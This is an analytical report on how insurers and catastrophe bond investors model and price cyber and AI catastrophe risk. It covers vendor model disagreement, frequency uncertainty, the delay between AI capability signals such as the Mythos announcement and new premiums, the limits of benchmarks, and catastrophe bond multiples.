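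The three models in the 2025 study disagree sharply even when Guy Carpenter gives them the same portfolio and aligns their settings.

| Model | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

CyberCube's 1-in-50 loss, $24.9 billion, is larger than the other two models' 1-in-200 losses. The annual chance of a loss above that amount is therefore 2% in CyberCube's model and less than 0.5% in the other two. An insurer that weighted the three models equally would estimate that chance at about 0.7% to 1%.

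The main reason is that the models differ on how many companies an average event would hit and, to a lesser extent, on how often events happen. All three rank ransomware and other malware as the largest source of extreme losses. Their estimates are furthest apart for cloud failures, the closest existing match for an outage at an AI provider. In CyberCube's model, cloud failures can be about as severe as a malware outbreak, while Moody's gives them the lowest estimates. According to a Guy Carpenter study summarised by ICMIF, an association of mutual and cooperative insurers, the models differ most in how they treat a company's revenue, particularly for extreme losses.

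This matters for catastrophe bonds because Moody's owns RMS, which calculated the probabilities for Beazley's bond. Investors who relied on those probabilities were using a vendor whose estimates for the whole market had been the lowest of the three. That gives investors a good reason to ask for a second model, though it does not prove the probabilities were too low, since RMS may have used a newer version of its model and Beazley's customers differ from the market as a whole. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) reports that Guy Carpenter's analysts warned insurers not to take cyber models at face value.

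Other studies estimate the damage from a chosen disaster but not how often it would happen. Beazley, Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re modelled three malware attacks they considered close to the worst technically possible. Munich Re's *Cyber accumulation risk from extreme malware events* puts the losses at more than twice the market's annual premium. Based on Guy Carpenter's figure for 2024 premiums, that would be more than $33 billion, or about 8% of the $400–450 billion in policy limits that Pain cites.

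Munich Re concludes that the market could absorb such an event, and its *Cyber Risks* extends this conclusion to several extreme scenarios. Munich Re sells cyber reinsurance, so it has an interest in the answer, and it also warns that the results are highly sensitive to the assumptions. Even if the market could absorb the loss, insurers may have charged too little to cover it, and some of them might not survive.

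Loss estimates can also differ because models define losses differently. Some earlier models counted all economic damage, or included losses that cyber policies usually exclude, such as cloud outages during a widespread power failure, according to Insurance Business' *Beazley, Munich Re, Gallagher Re unveil cyber risk model for malware events*. In 2015, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on the US electricity grid. Much of the insured loss from such an attack would fall outside cyber policies, so the modelled loss is not comparable with the figures in the tables.

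Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave insurers three cyber scenarios in a 2022 stress test: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a ransomware outbreak. Insurers were able to estimate the damage but had not agreed on how likely such events were, and the regulator afterwards asked the market to develop a consensus.

### When the frequency is uncertain

Suppose experts agree that the shared flaw in the first pricing example would cost an insurer $100 million, but disagree about how often it will strike. They have 80% confidence that the yearly chance is 0.5% and 20% confidence that it is 4%. The average is:

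**80% × 0.5% + 20% × 4% = 0.4% + 0.8% = 1.2%**

The insurer's expected loss is therefore $1.2 million a year. If it prices on the most likely frequency, 0.5%, it collects $500,000, less than half of that. Two thirds of the expected loss comes from a higher frequency that the experts think is probably wrong.

The effect on capital can be larger. At a probability just below 0.5%, the flaw would fall outside the 1-in-200 standard, but at 1.2% the $8 million capital charge from the first pricing example applies again.

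The 20% may be only a guess, but halving it to 10% still gives an average of 0.85%, which is 70% more than the likeliest value. To justify charging for 0.5%, an underwriter would have to be certain that the higher frequency was wrong.

If the true frequency of disasters stays constant, ten years without one should lower the estimate only from 1.2% to about 1.0%, but a disaster in the first year should raise it to 2.8%. Part of the jump in prices after a first AI catastrophe could therefore be a correct response to new evidence, even if insurers had plenty of capital left.

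### CyberCube's list of AI events

Better frequency estimates would not help if the model's list of events left out the ways AI can fail. In September 2026, CyberCube published a framework meant to extend the list. The company sells risk analysis to insurers, so it benefits if they decide their existing tools are not enough.

CyberCube's cyber model describes an event by its attacker, method, shared point of failure and resulting harm. Laux and colleagues argue that AI can appear in all four. It can give attackers new methods, be the service on which thousands of companies depend, act as an attacker itself, or cause harm with no attacker at all. The last two are hard to fit into cyber insurance, whose definitions often depend on whether someone acted maliciously.

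The new I2T2 framework sorts AI losses into four categories: information, intelligence, tactics and the technology stack. Information covers legal trouble from how a model was built or what it produces, and intelligence covers bad outputs and decisions. Tactics covers the use of AI to cause harm, and the technology stack is the chain of chips, data centres, models and software that AI services depend on. CyberCube divides these four categories into six event families.

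| Part of I2T2 | Event family | Example CyberCube gives |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Media, regulatory and protected information | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Intelligence | Output generation failure | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
| Intelligence | Automated decision failure | An Air Canada chatbot's promise of a refund that did not exist |
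| Intelligence and tactics | AI physical perils | A $243 million verdict against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| Tactics | Adversarial exploitation | Criminals' use of deepfake colleagues to steal about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup |
| Technology stack | Supply chain and dependency failure | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release |

The distinction between the second and third families is useful for insurers. In the second, a person receives a bad answer and decides whether to act on it, while in the third the AI acts by itself before anyone can notice the mistake.

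Most of the examples are expensive losses for one company, not accumulations. The last family is the most worrying for a reinsurer, because every user of a model could lose it at once. The US government forced the shutdown of Fable 5, a cause that a list of attacks and technical faults would miss. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but if the same thing happened to a model that businesses had used for a year, the claims could be far larger. Records of past outages would not help predict a political decision like this.

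CyberCube calls this a framework for quantifying AI risk, but the six families are only the first part of a catastrophe model. The framework gives no frequencies, numbers of victims or losses for them. It also includes a blank grid of the six families and eleven types of policy. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, reads the blank grid as a deliberate argument that each insurer must work out its own exposure. That argument is fair because policy wordings differ, but an insurer cannot calculate a loss until somebody has completed the grid.

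### What is still missing

Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to produce quantified AI catastrophe scenarios. Each scenario should define the event, include estimates of the largest plausible loss and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss, and trace how claims would spread between policies. It should also show how much of the loss would reach reinsurers and how much capital the loss would use up. Lloyd's and Cambridge have already done similar work for cyber catastrophes.

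They also find that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources, or how agents at different companies interact. Their figure of 80% for the three largest model providers describes the whole market, but an insurer needs to know which of its own customers use which provider, and for what. Most safety testers also examine one agent at a time, so they would miss failures that arise only when many agents interact.

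Technical models would miss some correlated losses because scanning a customer's software would not predict changes in the law. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeal court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for their AI's mistakes. Unexpected changes in liability law contributed to the US insurance crisis of the 1980s.

They do not think a lack of past losses makes the task hopeless. They argue that by the 1970s insurers were rating the danger of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, probably because the insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because there were few nuclear plants and each changed slowly, whereas companies already run millions of AI agents and rebuild them every few months. Inspecting three large model providers would be more practical than inspecting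 all those agents, if the providers agreed to it.

### Why insurers use the models anyway

Modellers reply that a scenario can be useful even if nobody knows its probability. Suppose one insurer would lose $80 million if a certain cloud provider failed, and another of the same size would lose $30 million. The first is more exposed whether the failure has a 0.1% chance or a 5% chance. If the first insurer's board will accept a loss of no more than $50 million, it can act before experts agree on the probability, by selling fewer policies to that provider's customers or buying reinsurance.

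The same approach helps insurers decide which risks to focus on. In the malware study, attacks that spread by themselves or through widely used software caused far larger insured losses than an attack on chosen targets. That ranking seems likely to hold even if the assumptions are far off.

Rankings are less reliable when portfolios have different weaknesses, and the vendors disagree about this kind of comparison. Suppose the first insurer would lose $80 million in a cloud failure and $30 million in a malware outbreak, while the second would lose $30 million and $70 million. If the cloud failure has a 2% yearly chance and the malware outbreak 1%, the first insurer has the higher expected loss, at $1.9 million against $1.3 million. If the cloud failure's chance is only 0.5%, the second insurer has the higher expected loss, at $850,000 against $700,000.

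A limit on exposure also works only if the insurer knows which customers share the dependency. Insurers can cap their losses from a cloud provider's failure because they have a fair idea of which customers use it. CyberCube has called for explicit modelling of AI providers as shared points of failure, but until insurers know which customers could not operate without a particular model, they will have to guess where to set the cap.

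## The delay between new AI capabilities and new prices

A new AI model may change the expected frequency of AI catastrophes while insurers are still debating it. Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon told Insurance Times (2026) that cyber insurance prices are based on past claims and that policies run for twelve months. Insurers therefore assume they will have time to observe a new danger before they reprice.

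A capability signal is published evidence of what an AI system can do, such as a test result or a demonstration. It can appear long before any claims. But premiums don't change until an insurer has quantified what the signal means for its risk and its customers' policies have come up for renewal.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security, for 27 years.

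Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, none of them insurers, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The eleven partners included Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase.

The UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its own tests six days later. Weiss reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while no other model finished it.

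The danger may have begun before the announcement. Weiss notes that some security experts say skilled users could have found many of the same flaws with older models months or even a year earlier. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in websites, but that its lead narrowed when the models had more computing power. Mythos's ability to exploit the flaws seems to have been newer.

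Access then widened unevenly. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a public version that refused cybersecurity tasks (Metz, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions for all customers. By October the company was again offering its newest models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced in November that Fable 5.2 was available to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. An insurer that has just finished assessing the evidence from April is therefore at least two versions behind.

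### From a test result to a premium

The table follows the April announcement through the steps that lead to a new price.

| Step | What happened, or will happen | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test | The AI Security Institute published its results | 6 days |
| Judgement about real attackers | Insurers' chief executives gave conflicting opinions | 3 to 9 weeks |
| Signs in incident data | Marsh published its October figures | About 7 months |
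| New frequency in a catastrophe model | CyberCube's September framework for AI losses contained none | More than 5 months |
| Main reinsurance renewal | 1 January 2027 | Almost 9 months |
| End of the last policy sold before that renewal | 31 December 2027 | Almost 21 months |

Insurers had the test results within a week but disagreed about what criminals would do with such a model. On 30 April the chief executive of Arch called Mythos a "real, current threat" to the cyber market, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market* (2026). In June Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer and reinsurer Everest, said the industry was in "the same arms race we were before AI". Two of his reasons were that the alarming case studies assumed a company with no defences and that criminals could not build a model like Mythos themselves, according to Insurance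 Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's results partly support the first reason, since it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. The second reason is weaker, because criminals only need to use such a model. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026).

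Evidence from claims did not settle the argument quickly. In June, Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel told Dyson that insurers had seen little sign of AI agents triggering mass claims. Marsh figures suggesting otherwise came out in November.

Modellers can change a frequency quickly once they have decided on a new one. CyberCube responded to Mythos within weeks, but it used its existing settings to calculate the odds of a bad year that it published. It was still working with security researchers to find out whether AI helped attackers or defenders more at each stage of an attack.

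Reinsurers have their main chance to change prices at the 1 January renewals. Anthony Cordonnier of the reinsurance broker Marsh Re expected them to look more closely at how contracts define an event, because AI could make losses cluster. But *Cyber reinsurance buyers willing to explore higher cessions at Jan 1 renewals* (Musselwhite, 2026) reported that he saw no obvious signs of reinsurers withdrawing capital. In mid-2026, Marsh Re had arranged aggregate cover for a European insurer with its lowest attachment point yet. Terms became more generous for at least that insurer after Mythos.

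Insurers don't have to wait for their reinsurers to raise prices. If an insurer had raised its prices on 8 April, and its policies renew evenly through the year, half of its customers would have been paying the new price by early October, and the rest would be paying it by April 2027. The slow route in the table takes almost 21 months because an insurer that waits for new reinsurance terms can still sell a one-year policy at the old price on 31 December.

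### What rates did after Mythos

Insurers and brokers discussed policy wording before price. Three weeks after the announcement, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reported talks about whether cyber policies should keep covering AI-assisted attacks automatically. The brokers Garlick interviewed did not expect prices to rise unless large losses appeared. In June, two WTW brokers saw no evidence that Mythos had changed prices, according to Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026). They instead expected insurers to ask customers harder questions, especially about how quickly those customers fix flaws.

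In July, S&P Global Ratings described two possible paths for insurers. They might raise rates gradually and stay profitable, or keep undercharging until several years of losses forced a sharp correction like that of 2021. S&P thought the gradual path was more likely because US rates were falling more slowly.

By October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, was warning of a tenfold rise in AI cyber risk. JPMorgan was one of the few companies that had used Mythos since April. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) pointed out that cyber rates were still falling. Worldwide cyber rates fell 4% in the third quarter while US rates were flat, according to Marsh figures reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026).

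Causes other than Mythos were already slowing the fall in US rates. In November 2025, Beazley's chief executive, Adrian Cox, called the US cyber market unprofitable (Gallin, 2025, *Lack of discipline in unprofitable US cyber market is somewhat surprising*). Dyson found that US prices were already close to flat in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic's announcement. Companies in Europe and America run much of the same software, so fear of Mythos should have supported prices in both places, but a worldwide fall of 4% alongside flat US rates means that prices outside the US kept dropping.

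Mythos may have affected prices even though they did not rise, because they might have fallen further without it. Hemenway reports that underwriters were examining cyber exposures linked to AI more closely in the third quarter, which could have discouraged some discounts. A better test than average prices would be to compare customers who fix flaws slowly with those who fix them quickly. If insurers took Mythos seriously, the slow ones should have received worse offers after April, even if the average price stayed the same.

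Growth in total premiums also would not show whether insurers have raised their rates. The research firm GlobalData expects worldwide cyber premiums to grow by 10% in 2027 as businesses respond to more attacks, according to Insurance Journal. Much of that growth could come from companies buying more cover at unchanged rates.

### Two repricings that followed losses

Insurers can change prices quickly once they have lost money. The best example in cyber insurance began in 2019, when criminals rented out ransomware to other criminals and a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep became public. CyberCube's staff saw claims rise during the year, but insurers as a group did not acknowledge the damage until early 2020, when their annual accounts showed a 30-point rise in loss ratios. According to CyberCube, they then raised rates quickly but took longer to change the security standards they required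 of customers.

The cyber insurance market took about a year to react to the first wave of claims, and prices took another one to two years to peak. Dyson reported in 2021 that Beazley's cyber prices were doubling in the middle of that year and that the increases had not slowed by November. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) reports that large companies also bought less cover in 2021 and 2022.

Even a sudden price rise takes time to improve an insurer's accounts. If an insurer doubles its rates on 1 March and its policies renew evenly through the year, only half of the cover it provides over the next twelve months is at the new rate, because the rest comes from policies it sold earlier.

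Prices responded faster to Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992, little more than four months before the next main reinsurance renewal. In 1993 catastrophe reinsurance cost five to seven times its historical average, an increase that Froot and O'Connell attributed mainly to lost capital.

Hurricane Andrew is therefore a poor guide to how quickly insurers will respond to an AI test result. Insurers got information from Mythos but lost no money to it. In 2019 they had both information and losses, because ransomware claims were costing them money and arriving fast enough for everyone to see. Even large losses may not raise prices for long when capital is plentiful. Howden Re notes that the price of property cover did not rise lastingly after the disasters of 2011 or after Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the other disasters of 2017.

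Directors' and officers' liability insurance shows how long the delay can be when claims develop slowly. Howden Re calculates that this line had an average combined ratio of 170% over the five years before prices began to rise. Insurers did not know at the time that the ratio was so high, because lawsuits were still unresolved.

The next repricing in cyber insurance may take longer than the one that followed the ransomware wave. In that wave, insurers mostly paid customers' own costs, which they learned about quickly. Criminals now rely more on stealing data, so a larger share of the cost comes from later lawsuits. Howden Re also expects AI to raise the number of attacks more than their severity, which could gradually reduce profits without any single event large enough to make all insurers reprice.

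A single large event could still push prices up sharply. Howden Re thinks a cyber loss comparable to hurricane losses in 2008, a moderate year, would be enough. It estimates that losses on the scale of worse hurricane years, such as 2005 and 2017, occur once every 10 to 18 years. If prices corrected only after a loss that large, there would be a 59% to 75% chance of no correction in the next five years.

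### The arithmetic of old data

Suppose the hazard, meaning the rate at which losses occur, doubles every 12 months. An insurer prices a one-year policy using the hazard from 12 months before the policy starts. The hazard is twice that level when the policy starts and four times that level when it ends. The average over the year is about 2.9 times the level used in the price, slightly below the midpoint of three because the hazard rises faster later in the year.

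If *L* is the age of the data in years and *D* is the time the hazard takes to double, the general formula is:

**Average hazard ÷ assumed hazard = 2^(L/D) × (2^(1/D) − 1) × D ÷ ln 2**

| Age of the data when the policy starts | Hazard doubles every 12 months | Hazard doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
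| 24 months | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |

The hazard keeps growing while a policy is in force, so even an insurer with fully current data would underprice the policy unless it charged for that growth in advance.

Reinsurers may face a longer delay. A quota share often covers every policy the insurer sells during the year, so a contract that begins in January can still pay for attacks in December of the following year. If the reinsurer prices from 12-month-old data and the hazard doubles every 12 months, the average hazard over those policies is about 4.2 times the assumed level. The reinsurer can recover some of the shortfall in premium if the insurer raises its own prices during the year, because the reinsurer receives a share of those premiums.

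Delay can also make insurance too expensive. If better defences halved the hazard every 24 months, an insurer using 12-month-old data would charge for about 1.7 times the true hazard.

These growth rates are only illustrations, and losses do not necessarily grow as fast as capabilities. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months. If losses grew as fast, the formula would give an average of 27 times the assumed hazard. Yet US insurers' cyber loss ratio rose by only about four points in 2025, which falling prices alone could explain. Risk & Insurance reports that the average time before attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. That is more than 1,700 times faster, but insurers' claims have not grown nearly as much. Attackers still need a victim who has not fixed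 the flaw, a way to make money and the time to carry out the attack.

The harm from the delay depends on which losses are growing. The insurer in the first pricing example expected $10 million of ordinary claims and charged $23 million. If ordinary claims were 2.9 times the expected level, it would pay about $29 million in claims and $4 million in expenses, and lose about $10 million. It would notice within a year and raise its prices.

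Suppose instead that ordinary claims stayed the same while the shared flaw's yearly chance rose from 1% to 2.9%. The expected loss would rise by only $1.9 million a year, and in 97 years out of 100 the accounts would look the same. The error could be larger if the insurer had started from a 0.3% chance. The same growth would raise it to nearly 0.9%, above the 0.5% threshold of the 1-in-200 standard, and add a capital charge of $8 million.

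An insurer that priced on forecasts to close this gap might still lag, because forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd himself, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

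An insurer that consulted AI experts would probably have had more recent information than one that relied on claims, but it would still have been out of date. Todd's review covers AI capabilities and AI companies' earnings, so it doesn't show that experts have also underestimated insured losses. The leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic about progress, might overestimate those losses if they assumed that attackers would use every new capability.

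### What benchmarks leave out

Most published evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests that measure how many tasks a model completes correctly. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objected that these tests were never meant for underwriting. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

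A model's benchmark score doesn't show whether its errors will affect many companies at once. Suppose a model scores 95% on a benchmark and is just as accurate when 1,000 companies each ask it one important question a day. If its errors are independent, about 50 companies get a wrong answer every day. If the companies all ask the same kind of question and the model gets it wrong for all of them at once, then all 1,000 get a wrong answer on about one day in twenty, and none do on the other days.

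High test scores can also hide differences that matter to an insurer. Risk & Insurance reports that leading models score about 95% on a common science test and 98% on a programming test. A model that improves from 98% to 99% gains only one point but makes half as many errors. Developers may also train models on the test questions, which raises scores without making the models more reliable at other work. Gallagher Re worries that if all developers train for the same tests, their models will become more alike and make more similar mistakes.

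The objection is weaker when an insurer is assessing attacks, because an AI model that breaks into a test network has done what the insurer fears. But the attack may go differently in a real company. Mythos completed the simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If an attacker could try five times and each attempt was independent, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. A company with good monitoring, however, might notice the first failed attempt and prevent the other four. The benchmark score could therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on the company's defences.

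Pocock also argues that restricted models create a new problem, because the people insurers rely on to evaluate AI cannot test them. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock told Rosanes. This overstates the problem, since the AI Security Institute and XBOW both tested Mythos, and insurers could learn something from similar models that anyone can use. Pocock also expected insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty, but any extra charge has so far been too small to stop worldwide cyber rates from falling.

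Better testing can be inexpensive. Gallagher Re wants testers to use realistic and hostile inputs and to repeat the tests when a model changes. It notes that one independent set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, a small sum compared with the premium a large company pays. Finding out which customers' systems fail together would cost more, because someone would have to test many companies' systems on the same inputs.

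### The case for waiting

An insurer that ignores a frightening test result may be acting sensibly, because most newly discovered flaws never lead to an attack and most attacks never lead to a large claim. Howden Re counted 8,158 posts in 2025 on the websites where criminals publish stolen data, up from 1,460 in 2020. An insurer that raised its prices in proportion would have charged more than five times as much in 2025 as in 2020. Yet fewer victims paid ransoms over that period, and insurers generally remained profitable while rates fell.

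Some major incidents cost insurers little. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for more than a month. But Dyson reports that it and other well-known incidents that year did not raise cyber insurance prices, partly because some victims had too little insurance or none. Underwriters could therefore learn much more from the attack about the danger to factories than about next year's claims.

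Suppose an insurer receives an alarming signal about a new AI capability and thinks there is a 10% chance that the capability will triple ordinary claims, from $10 million to $30 million, and a 90% chance that claims will stay the same. Expected claims rise to $12 million, so the insurer should add only $2 million, or about 9%, to its $23 million premium. Nine times out of ten the increase will prove unnecessary, and some customers may have left for cheaper competitors.

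In the tenth case, the insurer that waited pays an extra $20 million in claims. With about $100 million of capital, it can survive the loss and raise its prices at the next renewals, as insurers did in 2020. It can afford to wait because annual contracts limit how long one mistake can last. Waiting would also make more sense if attacks become more frequent but not much larger, as Howden Re expects. However, slow lawsuits could hide the mistake for several years.

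Waiting for claims before repricing is much riskier when the signal concerns a shared failure. Suppose the signal suggests that the yearly chance of a $100 million loss has risen from 1% to 3%. Over ten years, an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no such loss if the yearly chance is still 1%, and a 74% chance if it has risen to 3%. Ten years without a loss is the most likely result in both cases, so the first clear evidence of the higher risk may be a loss that uses up all of the insurer's capital.

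## Whether extreme losses are in fact underpriced

We cannot yet tell from claims whether insurers charge enough for extreme losses, but where the figures are public, we can compare the price of cover with a modelled estimate of the claims it will pay. The answer differs between ordinary cyber policies, reinsurance of an insurer's total yearly losses, and catastrophe bonds that pay out only after a huge event.

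### Why insurers think they charge enough

In July 2026, insurers and brokers told Dyson, a journalist at S&P Global, that cyber prices were still sufficient after almost three years of decline. Serena France-Hayhurst of the broker Marsh said prices remained above pre-2019 levels and claims were manageable, at least in Britain. These are the opinions of people who sell or arrange cover. S&P Global Ratings was more guarded, calling the sector "broadly profitable" but warning that competition could lead to underpricing.

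The analysts credit the profits partly to insurers dropping or repricing their worst customers and requiring better security from the rest. Companies also detect attacks sooner, sometimes with AI, and recover from them faster. These improvements should reduce ordinary claims and shorten some outages. They help less against a faulty update from a trusted supplier, which a well-run company may install sooner than a careless one.

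Pre-2019 prices are a weak standard for judging today's rates. Pain reports that cyber rates almost tripled in 2021 and 2022. A rate that tripled and then fell by 43%, as international rates have since the end of 2023, would still be about 70% above its starting level. But the Casualty Actuarial Society estimates that insured ransomware losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to $4–6 billion in 2025. Some of that growth came from more companies buying insurance, so the increase does not prove that today's rates are too low either.

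Beazley's accounts show that the margin may be thin. In 2025 its cyber division had revenue of $1,218 million, of which about $176 million was left after claims, expenses and the net cost of reinsurance. If the $274 million loss in its costliest disaster scenario happened once every ten years, the average cost would be $27 million a year, which the margin would easily cover. But if Beazley sold the same cover at rates 13% lower, matching the worldwide fall in 2025, it would lose about $158 million of revenue, which is almost the entire margin.

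Some of the largest price cuts have gone to customers that could make very large claims. France-Hayhurst told Dyson that UK rates were falling by 7% on average, but by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Insurers are also creating policies that cover small suppliers for income they lose when a cyberattack stops a large customer's production, as happened at Jaguar Land Rover. One attack on a carmaker could then lead to claims from hundreds of suppliers.

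The case for adequate prices applies only to cyber policies, not to silent coverage of AI errors in other policies.

### What catastrophe bond investors earn

Cyber catastrophe bonds provide the clearest evidence on pricing, because the trade press reports both what investors earn and their expected losses, as estimated by a model. According to CyberCube, insurers raised $415 million in late 2023 from the first four "144A" cyber bonds, named after a US rule that lets large institutions trade them among themselves. By the end of 2025, $1.235 billion was outstanding.

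Investors receive a spread, a yearly payment on top of the return on their collateral. The multiple is the spread divided by the modelled expected loss. The table shows Beazley's four bonds, with the latest split into its three layers. The figures for the latest bond come from Artemis.

| Beazley bond | Modelled expected loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series 2024-1 | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
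| Series 2024-2 | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
| Series 2024-3 | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| Series 2026-1, losses of $500–600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Series 2026-1, losses of $600 million–$1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Series 2026-1, losses of $1–1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

According to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, the rating agency AM Best calculated the same multiples and also found that the multiple on the insurer Chubb's cyber bonds fell from 6.7 to 5.4. All of these multiples are well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property catastrophe bonds.

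Part of the fall in Beazley's multiples comes from a higher estimate of the risk. The first bond and the lowest layer of the latest one both start to pay when a single event costs Beazley $500 million. Artemis reports that the modelled annual chance of such an event rose from 1.71% for the first bond to 2.33% for the latest. Yet investors accepted a lower spread for that layer, 10.5% compared with 13% for the first bond.

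AM Best thinks investors may be demanding less extra return for the novelty of cyber bonds, but also that Beazley and Chubb may have reassured them by sharing more information. Plentiful capital is another likely cause. In October 2026, spreads across the whole catastrophe bond market reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026). They fell again in November despite a small rise in the last week (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026). Most of these bonds cover natural disasters, so the fall in cyber spreads may not mean that investors are less worried about cyberattacks.

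Every price in the table predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that insurers had issued no new 144A cyber bonds in 2026 by early September. By July, S&P Global Ratings had found only one new cyber deal, a $35 million one from the reinsurer Hannover Re covering cloud outages. S&P attributes the shortage mainly to cheap reinsurance, which gave insurers little reason to sell bonds, rather than to a lack of willing investors. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that Beazley returned on 23 November with a bond of at least $200 million.

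### Why catastrophe cover costs several times its expected loss

Bond investors put up the whole sum at risk, so much of the spread compensates them for committing capital that usually goes unused. Suppose they want 5% a year for that commitment, on top of the expected loss.

| Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 1.5% | 6.5% | 4.3 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 11 |

The multiple is highest for the rarest disaster, even though investors charge the same 5% for their capital in every row. This helps explain why the top layer of Beazley's latest bond has the highest multiple. Its investors earn less above the expected loss (6.18 percentage points) than investors in the lowest layer (8.45 points).

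It is less obvious why investors should want as much as 5%. Hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes, so standard finance theory implies that a diversified investor should need little extra return for taking on hurricane risk. Yet the USAA hurricane bond paid far more than that. If Froot was right to blame expensive capital and reinsurers' market power, a high multiple can reflect scarce capital even when the model estimates the risk correctly.

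Cyber investors have more reasons to be cautious. Pain reports that they worry that a widespread attack could lower the prices of many other assets at the same time. S&P Global Ratings adds that cyber claims can take a long time to settle, during which investors may be unable to get their collateral back.

People also tend to dislike bets with unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the second. Similarly, in the 1990s, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that insurance underwriters wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain.

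In the earlier example, experts disagreed about how often a flaw would strike, and the weighted average of their estimates was 1.2% a year. An ambiguity-averse investor might raise the weight on the higher estimate, 4%, from 20% to 40%, and charge for an expected loss of 1.9%. That charge would more than cover the expected loss on average, but it would cover less than half of it if the true chance were 4%.

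Ambiguity aversion can weaken as investors get used to a product, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk. This may explain some of the fall in cyber multiples since 2024.

### How wrong the model could be

Suppose a bond pays a 10% spread and has a modelled expected loss of 1.5%, a multiple of about 6.7. The table shows what investors would earn on average if the true hazard were higher than the model's estimate.

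| True hazard compared with the model | Expected loss | Spread minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 times | 3% | 7% |
| 4 times | 6% | 4% |
| 6.7 times | 10% | 0 |
| 10 times | 15% | −5% |

The spread would cover the expected loss until the hazard reached almost seven times the modelled level. The spread also has to pay investors for bearing risk, so its size does not mean they believe the hazard is that high. If they need a spread at least 4 percentage points above the expected loss, the price is too low once the hazard exceeds four times the modelled level.

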